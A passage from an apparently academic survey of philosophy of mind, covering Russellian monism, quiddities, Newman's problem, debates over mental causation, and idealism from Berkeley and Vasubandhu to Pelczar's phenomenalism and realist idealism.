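He also predicts that the more meaningful an induced correlation is, the less reproducible it will be. Wittmann, who reviewed the book favourably, explains that on this view laboratories cannot produce such events on demand because they arise spontaneously in emotionally charged situations. The book dismisses a century of laboratory parapsychology in a sentence. Radin and the idealist reviewer object strongly because they believe those experiments found real effects, which most psychologists doubt.

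The prediction makes the theory very hard to test. If a striking coincidence recurred in an experiment, Atmanspacher would conclude that it was not an exceptional experience, and if it did not recur, the result would match his prediction. Researchers could run a less demanding test outside the laboratory by asking several thousand people to record their striking thoughts and dreams with the time, and comparing these with independently recorded events. This could show whether coincidences happen more often than would be expected by chance, but researchers would still have to rule out every ordinary cause of any excess.

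## Russellian monism: one set of properties beneath physics and experience

While Pauli and Jung put the common source of mind and matter behind both, where nobody can examine it, Russellian monists look for it inside ordinary matter. They start from Russell's point that physicists can tell us about the structure of things but almost nothing about their qualities, and suggest that experience comes from what physicists leave out. Chalmers introduced the name "Russellian monism" in 1997, and scholars still disagree about whether Russell held the view.

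### Three claims about mass

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* breaks the theory into three claims, which are easiest to follow with an example such as mass.

Structuralism about physics is the claim that physicists describe only how things are arranged in space and time and how that arrangement changes. When physicists say that one trolley has twice the mass of another, they are telling us that the same push accelerates the heavier one half as much and that it attracts other objects twice as strongly.

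Realism about quiddities is the claim that something underlies this behaviour. A ball tends to roll because it is round. Russellian monists think that mass is also a tendency, so something about the trolley's particles must give them that tendency.

Quidditism about consciousness is the claim that quiddities are relevant to consciousness. On most versions, the pain of the woman with the burnt hand consists of the quiddities in her brain, or of their arrangement together with the quiddities themselves. A dualist could accept the other two claims and reject this one, by saying that something fills the mass role but has nothing to do with pain.

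A ball is round because the points on its surface are all the same distance from its centre, so its roundness comes from relations among its parts. Leibniz suggested this explanation, which offers a reply to an apparent counterexample to structuralism. Roundness seems to be a counterexample because physicists describe it and yet it belongs to the ball itself. The philosopher Derk Pereboom calls properties like roundness relatively intrinsic. An absolutely intrinsic property belongs to a thing without coming from any relations, even those among its parts. Pereboom thinks quiddities are absolutely intrinsic.

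The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued in 1928 for linking quiddities to experience. He said that physicists know atoms only through "pointer readings" on instruments, but that in the case of his own brain he also knew that consciousness lay behind the readings. He expected that whatever lay behind other readings was similar in kind, though not always conscious. This generalises from a single case, and brains are unusual pieces of matter. But the idea is parsimonious, because one set of properties could both fill the roles that physics describes and give experience a place in the physical world.

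### Newman's problem

Russell claimed in 1927 that we know only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

Suppose all we know about four things is that some relation puts them in a line. The first has this relation to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth. We would still know very little about what they are. They might be four people in order of height, or they might be a teapot, the Moon, a sparrow and the Eiffel Tower. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary, so the pairs teapot–Moon, Moon–sparrow and sparrow–tower form a relation that puts these four things in a line.

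Four things form 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them. Of these, 24 put the four things in a line, one for each possible order. So some relation fits the description whatever the four things are, and we learn from it only that there are at least four things.

The same is true of more complicated structures and larger collections. If physicists knew only that the world's particles stand in *some* relations with a certain structure, they would know nothing about the particles except how many the structure requires.

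Philosophers disagree about how serious Newman's objection is. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two ways to read Russell. If we know only that some relations or other fit our theory, our knowledge is just a claim about how many objects exist. If we know the structure of the relations that actually hold, our knowledge is far from trivial, though we still can't say which objects they relate. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a theory restated in purely structural terms keeps its observable predictions, and only what it adds to them reduces to a claim about how many objects exist, so Newman did not reduce whole theories to such claims. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, denies that Newman showed structural knowledge to be uninformative.

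Russellian monists can use Newman's problem to argue for quiddities. Physicists plainly know more than how many things there are, so "heavier than" must differ somehow from an arbitrary relation, such as one that pairs a teapot with a tower. A natural explanation is that one thing is heavier than another because of what the two are like in themselves.

This support is limited, because the difference may have other explanations. Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, note that Chalmers's definition of structure allows concepts of law as well as logic and mathematics. No law of nature connects the teapot to the Moon and the Moon to the sparrow. Someone could therefore escape Newman's problem without mentioning quiddities by saying that physicists know about the *lawful* relations among things.

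### Do the roles need fillers?

Some philosophers of physics, including James Ladyman and Don Ross, think the world consists entirely of structure. Others, called dispositionalists, think tendencies such as mass are basic. Mørch's *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?* treats dispositionalism as a challenge to positing experiences underneath physical tendencies, since dispositionalists say these tendencies need nothing underneath them.

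Russellian monists usually answer with the example of a glass, which can't simply be fragile, because something about it must make it fragile. But the glass is fragile because of how its atoms tend to attract and hold one another, and physicists can describe these tendencies too. The example shows that the tendencies of large things depend on those of small things, but not that the smallest things must have something other than tendencies.

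Hiddleston (2017), in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, doubts the distinction between dispositional and categorical properties. He thinks that pure tendencies and pure qualities are the two ends of a spectrum, and that nearly everything scientists study lies in between. If mass lies in between, it isn't just a role that some other property has to fill.

Chalmers calls the structuralist views respectable but objects that they seem to leave a world without substance or qualities. Structuralists can accept that consequence. Russellian monists have a stronger reply if the conceivability argument works, because structure alone would then not be enough for pain. Since people do feel pain, our world must contain more than structure. The case for quiddities then depends on the conceivability argument, which many physicalists reject.

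*Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* (Morris 2016) shows why Russellian monists should be reluctant to say that a world of pure structure is possible. If God could have made all the world's structure without quiddities, they would be needed only to produce experience, and the theory would no longer solve two problems with one set of properties.

### What the fillers might be

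Russellian monists disagree about what quiddities are. There are four main options.

| Quiddities are | What this means for an electron | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences | it feels something, probably nothing like pain or seeing red | explaining how tiny experiences make up a human one |
| Protophenomenal | it feels nothing, but many particles in the right arrangement do | explaining why these properties produce feeling |
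| Neutral | its nature is neither mental nor physical | saying anything positive about that nature |
| Physical | its nature is physical but not structural | finding a physical property that could help to explain experience |

These options overlap, since neutral and physical quiddities would usually be protophenomenal too. In idealist versions, discussed later, both the structure and the quiddities are mental. The difficulty in the first row is the combination problem, and other versions have a similar one.

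Chalmers defines a protophenomenal property as one that feels like nothing on its own but can make up experiences together with others, perhaps in the right structure. This definition is too broad, because an ordinary physicalist could say the same about the electrical properties of neurons. Chalmers therefore also requires that protophenomenal properties be distinct from structural ones, and that someone who knew all about them and their arrangement could work out the resulting experience by reasoning alone. Type-B physicalists do not believe that any properties meet both conditions.

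Critics reply that Jackson's Mary could learn all the protophenomenal facts in her black-and-white room and still not know what red looks like. If so, the argument against physicalism also counts against protophenomenal quiddities. Torin Alter answers that Mary can learn every structural fact because the colourless language of science can express it, but that this language perhaps cannot express protophenomenal facts. He may be right, but then nobody can state a protophenomenal fact and check whether an experience follows from it.

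Pereboom has looked for candidates for physical quiddities in the history of philosophy. One is prime matter, which in the Aristotelian tradition is the underlying stuff that takes on shapes and sizes. Another is solidity, which John Locke thought explains why two bodies cannot move into the same place. A third is a causal power that makes it true that an electron would attract a proton. But it seems that Mary could understand solidity and causal powers in her room. If quiddities are like this, it is hard to see how they would help explain why red looks the way it does.

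### Russellian monism on the grid

The answers depend on what counts as a physical copy of the woman's injured body. On Chalmers's narrow meaning of "physical", the copy must match only the roles, while on the wide meaning it must also match the quiddities that fill them.

| | No experience | Pain | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No body** | nothing there at all | possible only if quiddities can make up pain without physical structure | possible only if quiddities can make up calm without physical structure |
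| **Injured body, same structure** | possible with other quiddities | the ordinary case | possible with other quiddities |
| **Injured body, same structure and quiddities** | impossible | the ordinary case | impossible |

A structural copy of the woman may feel calm or nothing at all, because different quiddities might fill the mass and charge roles in its brain. But a copy with the same quiddities in the same arrangement must be in pain, because her pain consists of them. The same reasoning applies to the resting body, with pain and calm exchanged. So conscious and physical states are separable on the narrow meaning of "physical" but not on the wide one.

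Some Russellian monists would reject the last row of the table. They think that human experience emerges from quiddities through causal laws rather than consisting of them. Under different laws, even a complete copy of the woman could feel nothing. This view is close to dualism, and it brings back the problem of how experience fits into physical causation.

If quiddities are experiences, every physical state involves some experience, though a stone need not have a total experience of its own. If they are protophenomenal, most physical states may involve no experience. Every human experience has a corresponding physical state in the wide sense of "physical", but some possible experiences may not, because quiddities absent from our world might make up experiences that no arrangement of our particles could produce.

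The wide meaning of "physical" may not deserve the name. Barbara Montero argues that it does, because quiddities underlie the whole world and are not there especially for the sake of minds. Morris replies that this defence weakens if quiddities can be swapped. If a zombie copy of our world had different quiddities that filled the mass role equally well, the only thing setting ours apart would be that they produce experience, which would make them look specially tied to minds.

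### Howell's argument that feelings would be idle

Alter and Coleman use "contingency thesis" for the claim that quiddities and the roles they fill are not necessarily connected. In a swapped-quiddity case, a different quiddity fills a role, and in an absent-quiddity case, no quiddity does.

Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, argues that the possibility of swaps makes experience causally useless. In his example, which uses negative charge, "red" and "green" stand for two simple feelings a particle might have, though real ones would presumably be much stranger.

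| World | Which feeling fills the negative-charge role | What red does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | fills the charge role |
| 2 | green | fills the role of negative spin |
| 3 | either red or green | fills the charge role |

Red feels the same in worlds 1 and 2 but has different effects. In world 3, red and green feel different but have the same effects. Howell concludes that how a quiddity feels has nothing to do with what it does, just as a brick's redness has nothing to do with its breaking a window.

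If Howell is right, the woman's pain might still help to move her hand, but its painfulness would have no more effect on the movement than the colour of the pears has on the reading of Honderich's scale. The same result made epiphenomenalism hard to believe. Howell adds that the feelings cannot gain influence when they combine in a brain, because the brain would then have new powers that break causal closure.

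Howell considers the objection that Barack Obama had the powers of the presidency even though Mitt Romney might have won the election. He answers that Obama had those powers because he was president, not because he was Obama. Similarly, a particle with a red quiddity would repel electrons because red filled the charge role, not because of what red is like.

### Alter and Coleman's reply

Alter and Coleman think Howell's argument depends on an ambiguity in "possible". Swaps might be possible under different laws of nature, or under the laws we have.

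If swaps require different laws, they are not evidence about what causes what in our world. Striking a match causes it to light, even though striking might have done nothing under other laws. Likewise, red could contribute to the effects of charge in our world even if green would have done so in another. By contrast, the brick's colour is irrelevant because a blue brick would break the window under *our* laws.

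Howell has a good argument if swaps are possible under our laws, but Alter and Coleman say that Russellian monists should deny that they are. The laws of nature include laws that link quiddities to roles, and if red fills the charge role by law, green cannot fill it while that law holds.

This reply works against the argument as Howell states it, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that our world is not like world 3, where the laws allow either red or green to fill the role, and physicists could not tell the difference because red and green would behave identically. Alter and Coleman note that this might lead to another version of the argument, but they leave it for another time.

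The other weakness is that the laws linking quiddities to roles seem arbitrary. Alter and Coleman acknowledge that these laws may look just as arbitrary as the dualist's psychophysical laws. A law might give red the role of charge even though nothing about red suits it to that role. Red would then have effects, but we would still have no idea why that feeling should have them.

Russellian monists could say instead that quiddities and roles go together necessarily. Alter and Coleman point out that ruling out every swap and every absence requires each quiddity to necessitate its role and vice versa. This two-way necessity would change the grid, since even a purely structural copy of the woman would have to be in pain. Conscious and physical states would then be inseparable on either meaning of "physical".

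Howell accepts that a necessary link might save the theory from his argument, but he thinks it would remove the reason for adopting the theory. Russellian monists reject ordinary physicalism because they can conceive of the physical without experience. If they can believe in a necessary link whose absence seems conceivable, then so can type-B physicalists. Alter and Coleman reply that we know very little about quiddities, so we may fail to notice that a zombie is as impossible as a round square. Ordinary physicalists can't make this reply, because they don't believe in quiddities. Still, Alter and Coleman admit that the case for Russellian monism is weaker if it relies on the hope that knowing more would settle the question.

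### Mørch's phenomenal powers

In *Phenomenal Powers*, Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that pain necessarily makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, and that we can understand why.

She admits that people often put up with pain, for example to clean a wound, and that some masochists seek it for the pleasure it brings. She claims that pain leads people to try to avoid it when no other motive interferes. The claim covers only the attempt, not whether the woman's hand then moves.

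Mørch thinks we can't conceive of pain making someone pursue it *because* of how it feels, though we can perhaps conceive of pain with no effects, or of a law that links pain to pursuit. With billiard balls, we can't tell by reasoning alone that the second ball will roll away, even if we assume that a collision must have some effect because of what the balls are like.

Mørch illustrates this with Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and has never heard that people dislike it. After she is cured, she touches a live wire to find out what pain is like, and she is so curious that she holds on until someone switches off the current. Maya has never seen pain make anyone avoid it, but Mørch thinks she could now predict that it would.

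Pain asymbolia is an obvious problem for this view. People with this condition say they feel pain but it doesn't bother them, and they don't try to avoid it. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who concluded that normal pain has two parts, a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. She therefore restricts her claim to pain that includes the unpleasantness.

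A critic could say that this makes the claim trivial, because "unpleasant" just means "such that people want it to stop". Mørch answers that unpleasantness is a feeling in its own right, and some patients have reported unpleasantness that they could not describe any further. These reports suggest that unpleasantness can occur separately from the sensation, but Mørch needs evidence that we could identify it without thinking of it as something we want to stop, and the reports do not provide that.

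If Mørch is right about pain, no feeling exactly like pain could play the role of pleasure. This rules out cases like worlds 1 and 2, where one feeling plays different roles. It doesn't rule out different feelings that play the same role, since she thinks Maya could not have worked out how pain feels from a description of its effects. So a structural copy of the woman might have a different unpleasant feeling, or perhaps none.

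A necessary effect is also much harder to see in Howell's red and green. Mørch suggests that colour experiences may have powers too weak for us to notice, or may have effects only when combined with beliefs. She also argues that feelings are the only things whose power to produce effects we can understand. If we should believe only in powers we understand, then on her view the powers of particles such as electrons are also feelings, or something close to them. Many physicalists would reject that condition and accept that we don't know why electrons repel one another.

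Mørch's *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* discusses why pain goes with things that harm us, such as burning and suffocation. A later section covers this question.

### Are quiddities enough for experience?

Russellian monists often say that we can't run the zombie argument against them because we don't know what quiddities are like. In *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties*, Justin Mendelow (2023) tries to avoid this defence by relying only on the idea that quiddities are intrinsic, meaning that a thing has them in itself.

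If a ball is round in itself, its roundness doesn't require anything to be true of other objects, so it could be round in an otherwise empty universe. Twelve round balls could be stacked in a pyramid or scattered millions of kilometres apart, so their roundness doesn't guarantee that they form a pyramid.

The quiddities of the particles in the woman's brain belong to the particles, but the pain belongs to her. By the same reasoning, all the particles could have their quiddities without anyone being in pain. Mendelow concludes that intrinsic quiddities alone do not necessitate human experience, whatever they may be like.

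Russellian monists can reply that the arrangement matters too. Twelve balls and the right distances between them guarantee a pyramid, and many Russellian monists already say that experience needs structure as well as quiddities. This affects the top row of the grid, because if pain requires quiddities to be related in certain ways, a bodiless mind in pain would need those relations too. It would have a structure of its own, and it is unclear how different that would be from having a body.

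Mendelow has a second argument, directed only at Pereboom, who thinks that structural properties do not produce experience but that adding absolutely intrinsic ones might. The roundness of a ball with parts is structural, while the roundness of a ball without parts would be absolutely intrinsic, yet both balls have the same shape and tend to roll. Likewise, a real brick is solid because of forces between its particles, and a brick made of perfectly solid atoms would be solid for a different reason, but each would stop a hand. So the fact that a property is absolutely intrinsic does not by itself give us reason to think that it can do what structural properties can't.

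Pereboom could answer that some absolutely intrinsic property, unlike roundness and solidity, has a special nature that does produce experience. Mendelow replies that the special nature alone would then explain the experience, and that nothing shows a structural property couldn't have that nature too.

Other Russellian monists can avoid this second argument by saying more about quiddities, such as that they are tiny experiences. But Mendelow points out that they can then no longer defend their view by appealing to our ignorance of quiddities. Once we know what quiddities are like, we can ask whether we can conceive of all of them, in the same arrangement, without the woman's pain.

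## Idealism that builds the physical world from appearances

Some idealists start with experience and try to build matter out of it, whereas Russellian monists start with matter and look for experience inside it. On the idealists' view, there is a table in the kitchen because of how things look and feel to people there, or how they would look and feel if someone went in. Chalmers calls this anti-realist idealism, and contrasts it with the view that physical things have a mental nature but exist whether or not they appear to anyone. Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism is a different claim because it applies only to the world as we can know it, not to the unknowable things in themselves.

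### Berkeley's table

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), George Berkeley uses "idea" for anything a mind is directly aware of, including a colour, a smell or a pain. People notice that a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and firmness go together, and they call the combination an apple. For Berkeley, an apple is nothing more than that combination. When he says that the table in his study exists, he means that he sees and feels it, that he would perceive it if he were in the study, or that some other mind perceives it now.

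Berkeley's basic argument is that we perceive houses and mountains, that we perceive only our own ideas, and that ideas can't exist unless a mind perceives them. He concludes that houses and mountains can't exist unperceived. Most of his opponents deny that we perceive only our own ideas. When a woman looks at a pan, they say, her experience is in her mind but the pan is not.

Berkeley denies that our ideas could be copies of things outside the mind. He argues that an idea can only be like another idea, since it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible. But one thing can represent another without resembling it in that way, as a silent musical score represents a tune.

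He also asks us to imagine a mind that has exactly our sensations, in the same order, with no external bodies to cause them. That mind would have as much reason as we do to believe in external bodies. This is a good argument that our sensations don't prove such bodies exist, but it doesn't show that there are none.

### The tree nobody is thinking of

In the *Treatise*, Berkeley offers to give up his whole case if anyone can conceive of a thing we perceive, such as a tree, existing outside every mind. If we picture a park full of trees with nobody in it, he replies that we are still thinking of the trees, so they are in our minds. To meet his challenge, we would have to conceive of a tree that nobody is conceiving of, which he says is a contradiction.

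The usual diagnosis is that he confuses the act of thinking with what the thought is about. Compare two claims:

- There is a tree that I am conceiving of and that nobody is conceiving of.
- I am conceiving that there is a tree that nobody is conceiving of.

The first is a contradiction, but the second isn't, because the thought need not be about any particular tree. Similarly, human beings will only ever think of finitely many whole numbers individually, and there are infinitely many, so there are some that nobody will ever think of. We can know this without thinking of any particular one of them.

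### God and the empty garden

Berkeley holds that things exist only while some mind perceives them. Furniture needn't vanish when everyone leaves the room, he argues, because another mind may still perceive it. In the *Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), he argues that there must be such a mind. People who open their eyes in daylight can't choose what they see, so something else must cause their sensations. Ideas can't do this because they are inactive, and Berkeley has already rejected matter. The cause must therefore be a mind, and because the sensations are so orderly, that mind must be wise and powerful. For Berkeley, the laws of nature are the rules God follows in giving us sensations.

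Even if this argument works, it shows only that God causes our sensations. God might give a gardener the experience of a tree every time she looked, without perceiving any tree in between. Berkeley thinks that nothing could give us ideas unless it had ideas itself. But he also says that God causes people pain, and knows what pain is, without ever feeling any. If so, perhaps God can also give the gardener the sight of a tree without seeing one.

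Berkeley could answer that God has an idea of the tree without having any sensations. The tree in God's mind would then not consist of colours and textures as we see and feel them, and it isn't clear in what sense the gardener's tree would have continued to exist. According to Taylor's review of *Idealism*, Helen Yetter-Chappell replaces God with a vast unity of consciousness.

### Vasubandhu on dreams and hell

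The Indian Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu dealt with similar worries in his *Twenty Verses*, more than a thousand years before Berkeley. Silk's *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)* (2016) gives the Sanskrit and Tibetan texts with an English translation. Scholars have disagreed about whether Vasubandhu denied that external objects exist or only that we experience them. Hillis argues in *An introduction and translation of Vinitadeva's explanation of the first ten verses* that he denied their existence.

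BDK America's *The Treatise in Twenty Verses on Consciousness Only* sets out the objections. If there are no external objects, why do we see a certain thing only in certain places and at certain times? Why does everyone there see it, not just one person? And why does real food nourish us when food in a dream doesn't?

Vasubandhu replies that dreamers also see things at particular places and times, although the things are not there. His example of shared experience is the hungry ghosts of Buddhist belief, who all see rivers of pus. He adds that dreams can have real effects, as when an erotic dream causes an emission of semen.

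He thinks hell has all these features at once. Its inhabitants see the same guards in the same place, and the guards hurt them. But he argues that the guards can't be real beings, because real beings standing on the same red-hot iron would suffer too. He concludes that a stable, shared world can cause pain without any external objects.

The examples from dreams should be somewhat persuasive to anyone. The examples of the ghosts and the guards could persuade only people who already believed in such beings, as Vasubandhu's Buddhist opponents did. Shared experience is the hardest of these features to explain. He explains it by karma, saying that beings who acted alike in the past now have matching experiences. Many readers will find this harder to believe than the existence of external objects.

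Berkeley thinks that whether two people ever see the same thing is partly a question of words. If builders replaced all the rooms of a house but left its outer walls standing, people could disagree about whether it was still the same house while agreeing about everything else about it. He adds that anyone who wants a single original behind two people's perceptions can find it in God's mind.

### A rock on Mars

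John Stuart Mill kept much of Berkeley's theory in 1865 but left out God. Riley (2023), in *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, quotes Mill's definition of matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". Mill pointed out that a fire burns out and corn ripens whether or not anyone is there. On his view, these are changes in the sensations of warmth or food that people could have. His theory resembles the phenomenalism that some readers find in Mach, but it includes possible sensations as well as actual ones.

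Suppose there is a rock on Mars that nobody has seen. Chalmers gives the basic translation, which is that if we experienced going to a certain place on Mars, we would experience a rock. It takes several steps to spell this out:

1. Describe the journey as a series of experiences, such as the pressure of lift-off, a red disc that grows in the window for months, a landing, and a view of a certain crater rim on the left.
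2. Add what would come next. Someone who had this series of experiences and then seemed to look down would see a rough brown shape.
3. Add more conditionals of the same kind. If they seemed to walk round the shape, it would change in a certain way. If they seemed to kick it, they would feel resistance and a sore toe.
4. Require these experiences to fit in with everyone else's, so that dreaming of a rock on Mars doesn't count.

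Roderick Chisholm objected in 1948 that no such conditional follows from the object's existence. The rock could be there while a dust storm hid it, or while the astronaut was hallucinating. If we added "in good light and with healthy eyes", we would have to translate light and eyes too, because they are physical things, and the new translations would need conditions of their own.

*Defending Phenomenalism* (Pelczar 2019) avoids this by treating the rock as a potential for experiences that fit with all the other potential experiences, instead of defining it with conditionals. *Phenomenalism* (Pelczar 2022) develops the theory at book length. According to *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects* (Smithson 2025), the book uses conditional probabilities to analyse the conditionals. The rock's existence would then mean roughly that someone who had the landing experiences would be very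 likely to have the rock experiences. An occasional dust storm is no longer a counterexample, because a probability can be high without being 1.

Pelczar compares such a potential to a radioactive atom's potential to decay, rather than to a glass's fragility. As far as physicists know, nothing further explains why the atom can decay, and Pelczar thinks potentials for experience are basic in the same way.

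### Berkeley and Pelczar on the grid

Pelczar wants to combine monism with the intuition that there could have been a world physically just like ours with no experience in it. Russellian monists can allow this only for worlds that share our structure. Pelczar can allow it without that restriction, because a potential for experience can exist even if nobody ever has the experience. The table below extends the grid to whole worlds. Berkeley didn't discuss zombies, so the answers listed for him are inferences from his theory.

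| | Berkeley | Pelczar |
|---|---|---|
| Pain or calm with no body | possible | possible |
| Injured body with no experience | possible if another mind perceives the body | possible |
| Injured body with calm | possible under other laws | possible under other laws |
| Physical world in which nobody experiences anything | impossible | possible |
| Physical world in which experience is impossible | impossible | impossible |

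For Berkeley, the woman's burnt hand and damaged nerves are one set of ideas, and her pain belongs to another. God connects them by laws that he could have chosen differently. For Pelczar, her body is a potential for experiences such as seeing the burn or scanning her brain. Part of that potential may be for pain, but that part might never be realised.

Bodiless minds are possible because a mind could have a pain without any further pattern of actual or possible experience that would count as a body. But minds with nothing physical behind them may still have bodies. Pelczar imagines a "Ghost World" that consists of minds that cause one another to have all the experiences we have. He says this world contains trees and bodies. He thinks the ghosts' trees are like the trees of ancient Greeks and modern physicists, who agree that there are trees but disagree about what trees are.

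On either theory, a stone has no experience of its own, but it must be possible to experience the stone. Not every experience needs a matching object, since someone can dream of surfing a mile-high wave that does not exist.

Pelczar's view allows all nine cells of the original grid, so a monist can hold that conscious and physical states are separable. On this view, physical facts depend on which experiences are *possible*, and this doesn't settle what experiences anyone has. But Pelczar has no new answer to the causal argument, and he admits that phenomenalists, like dualists, may have to accept that experiences have no physical effects.

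### States nobody could tell apart

If physical facts depend on actual and possible experience, no two physical states can differ unless some actual or possible experience differs too. Berkeley used a similar idea against Newton's absolute space. He argued that a body alone in the universe could not move, because it would have nothing to move towards or away from.

Phenomenalists might therefore say that physicists count too many states. In classical mechanics, a universe of a thousand particles has a state space of 6,000 dimensions. But nobody could notice if everything were five metres to the left, or drifting together at a constant speed. If we count states that differ only in these ways as one, the state space has 5,994 dimensions.

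Pelczar extends this to rival theories. If one theory included "zeta particles" and another "omega waves", and no observation could ever favour either, he says they would describe the same physical world in different ways, like two map projections. His historical example is John von Neumann's proof that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are empirically equivalent, after which physicists stopped arguing about which was right.

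But physicists can also translate those two theories into each other, which may not be possible for every pair of theories that make the same predictions. David Bohm's version of quantum theory matches the standard predictions but gives particles definite positions at all times. Many physicists and philosophers regard it as a rival picture of the world.

The meaning of "could never" also matters. Suppose all our experiences occurred in brains in vats, and a law of nature prevented anyone from perceiving the vats. That world seems to contain the same experiences as ours but no trees. If the possible experiences were also the same, the case would refute phenomenalism. Pelczar replies that they are not the same, because people in that world would see vats if the law didn't hold.

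This answers the objection, but it means that experiences can help determine what the physical world is like even when the laws of nature forbid them. By that standard, two universes that differ only in their overall speed might be different after all, because under other laws people might be able to measure that speed. Phenomenalists could still deny that overall speed is a real feature, but they would need some other reason.

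### Illusions and hallucinations

An oar looks bent when one end is in water. If the oar is made of appearances, it seems it must really be bent. Berkeley answers that someone who sees a crooked oar isn't wrong about what they see. They are wrong only if they infer that the oar will feel crooked, or will look crooked out of the water. He says dreams are unreal because they don't connect with the rest of our lives, and Pelczar says the same of hallucinations.

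This works well for ordinary mistakes, but it implies that an experience that fitted perfectly with everyone's actual and possible experiences could not be a hallucination. It also implies that if a demon had been giving us all our experiences, there would still be tables. Chalmers thinks this has some value as a reply to scepticism, but that we can have the same advantage without phenomenalism.

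### Before there was anyone to see

Dinosaurs lived long before any human being, which is a problem for a view that builds the physical world from appearances. Berkeley faced a biblical version of this problem, since Genesis puts plants before people. He replied that God always knew about everything, and that the plants became perceptible to other minds when God created them. He added that if he had been there, he would have seen them appear in the order Genesis gives.

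Without God, phenomenalists have to rely on what people would have seen. Nobody could have survived the heat of the early universe, so if "possible" means "possible for a creature like us under the actual laws", there may have been no possible experiences then. In his book, Pelczar imagines ideal observers at every point of view in space and time. According to Riley, they are meant to explain why different people's perceptions agree, but phenomenalists could also appeal to them for the early universe.

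But what made it true, before there were any minds, that such an observer *would* have seen something? David Armstrong held that every potential must depend on something that isn't just a potential. Pelczar replies with the example of radon. About half of radon atoms decay within four days. In another possible world, each atom has a 90% chance of decaying in that time but, by a fluke, only half do. The chance of exactly five out of ten atoms decaying would be 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about one in 670, and the chance for all the atoms in a world would be far smaller, but still not zero. The same events would happen there as in our world, but the atoms would have different potentials, so the actual events don't determine the potentials.

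This is a good argument that potentials can be basic. It gives less support to the claim that potentials can belong to nothing, because in both worlds the potentials belong to radon atoms. Before there were minds, Pelczar's world would have contained potentials for experience that belonged to nothing.

### A very large coincidence

Chalmers thinks the most important objection to phenomenalism is that it can't explain why possible experiences are so orderly. A table looks one way from the door and a slightly different way from the window, and it will look much the same tomorrow. Most people would explain this by saying that one table causes all these experiences. Phenomenalists can't say this if the table itself consists of facts about possible experience.

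Suppose ten people could look at the table from different places, and each might see any one of ten shapes. There are 10¹⁰ combinations, and everyone sees the same shape in only ten of them. If nothing connected these ten facts, the chance of agreement would be one in a billion. For all the objects in the world and all the ways people might look at them, it would be far smaller. Donald Hoffman's conscious realism holds that the objective world consists entirely of conscious agents. Chalmers thinks a severe version of the same objection applies to this view if all the agents are on the scale of people and animals.

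Pelczar thinks some of the potentials explain others. For example, he accepts that a river delta forms because a river drops silt for thousands of years, and adds that the river, the silt and the delta are all potentials for experience. In earlier work, he argued that a relatively small set of basic conditionals, which match the laws of physics and the starting conditions, could explain the rest.

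Chalmers replies that even this smaller set is enormous, because it includes the fact that the laws of physics seem true wherever anyone looks. Pelczar concedes that his theory is complicated but thinks theories that add a separate physical world have worse problems. Riley instead defends phenomenalism by saying that it was never supposed to explain the order in our experiences. He thinks nobody, including realists, knows what lies behind that order.

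Every explanation stops somewhere, and realists can't say why the laws of physics hold. But stopping at one table and a few laws is much simpler than stopping at a separate fact for every possible glance. With Riley's reply, Pelczar's theory loses the simplicity he claims for it, so the objection seems to succeed on this point.

Phenomenalists could say that tables are made of appearances while allowing that something other than experience causes the order in those appearances. Smithson takes this view. He compares tables with rainbows, which exist because people in the right places have, or would have, matching rainbow experiences, and he assumes that an underlying physical reality makes the experiences match. Chalmers prefers to say that physical things are whatever normally causes the appearances, and he doubts that counting the appearances as physical, but not their causes, is a stable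 position. In *Phenomenalism or the Causal Theory of Objects*, Fumerton (2025) asks whether a causal theory of this kind is more plausible than Pelczar's phenomenalism. An idealist can agree with Chalmers and identify the physical world with the causes of appearances, but must then show that those causes are mental.

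## Idealism that puts a mental world behind appearances

Chalmers calls the view that the physical world exists whether or not anyone observes it, but has a mental nature, "realist idealism". On this view, a table is still there when nobody is in the kitchen, and it causes the appearances people have when they come in. Physicists describe the table's structure correctly, and realist idealists add that the things with this structure are experiences.

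Two people can play chess with wooden pieces, or they can play blindfold, calling out their moves and keeping the position in their heads. Someone who reads only the list of moves can't tell which they did. Realist idealists think physicists are in that reader's position, and that the world they describe exists in one mind or in many.

According to realist idealists, the experiences that make up a table need not be experiences *of* a table, and might be nothing like seeing wood, as long as they affect one another in the pattern that physicists have found. Berkeley and Pelczar instead hold that the table consists of how it looks and feels.

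Realist idealism is close to the kind of Russellian monism on which quiddities are experiences, but it is stricter because it requires everything basic to be mental, whereas a Russellian monist can say that mass is an experience and space is not. Chalmers sees three advantages in this requirement: there is only one kind of basic property, everyone has some idea of what that kind is like, and idealists don't have to explain how something mental could affect something that isn't.

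The philosopher Graham Oppy disputes the claim that idealism is simpler than naturalism. As Taylor reports, Oppy argues that idealists accept all the sofas, rivers and stars that naturalists accept, and add minds and their contents. Taylor answers that naturalists need three basic kinds of thing (spacetime, properties and sets), while idealists need only minds. This count is unfair to naturalists, because minds have properties too, and idealists who do mathematics also need sets. Idealists do seem to have fewer basic kinds of *concrete* thing, but only if they can show that space and time are mental.

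### Small, middle-sized and cosmic minds

Chalmers sorts idealists by which minds they treat as basic.

| | Basic minds | Historical example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-idealism | those of particles such as quarks and photons | Leibniz, in part | relating separate minds in space, and combining them into human minds |
| Macro-idealism | those of people and perhaps animals | Berkeley, if we leave out God | accounting for places where there are no people or animals |
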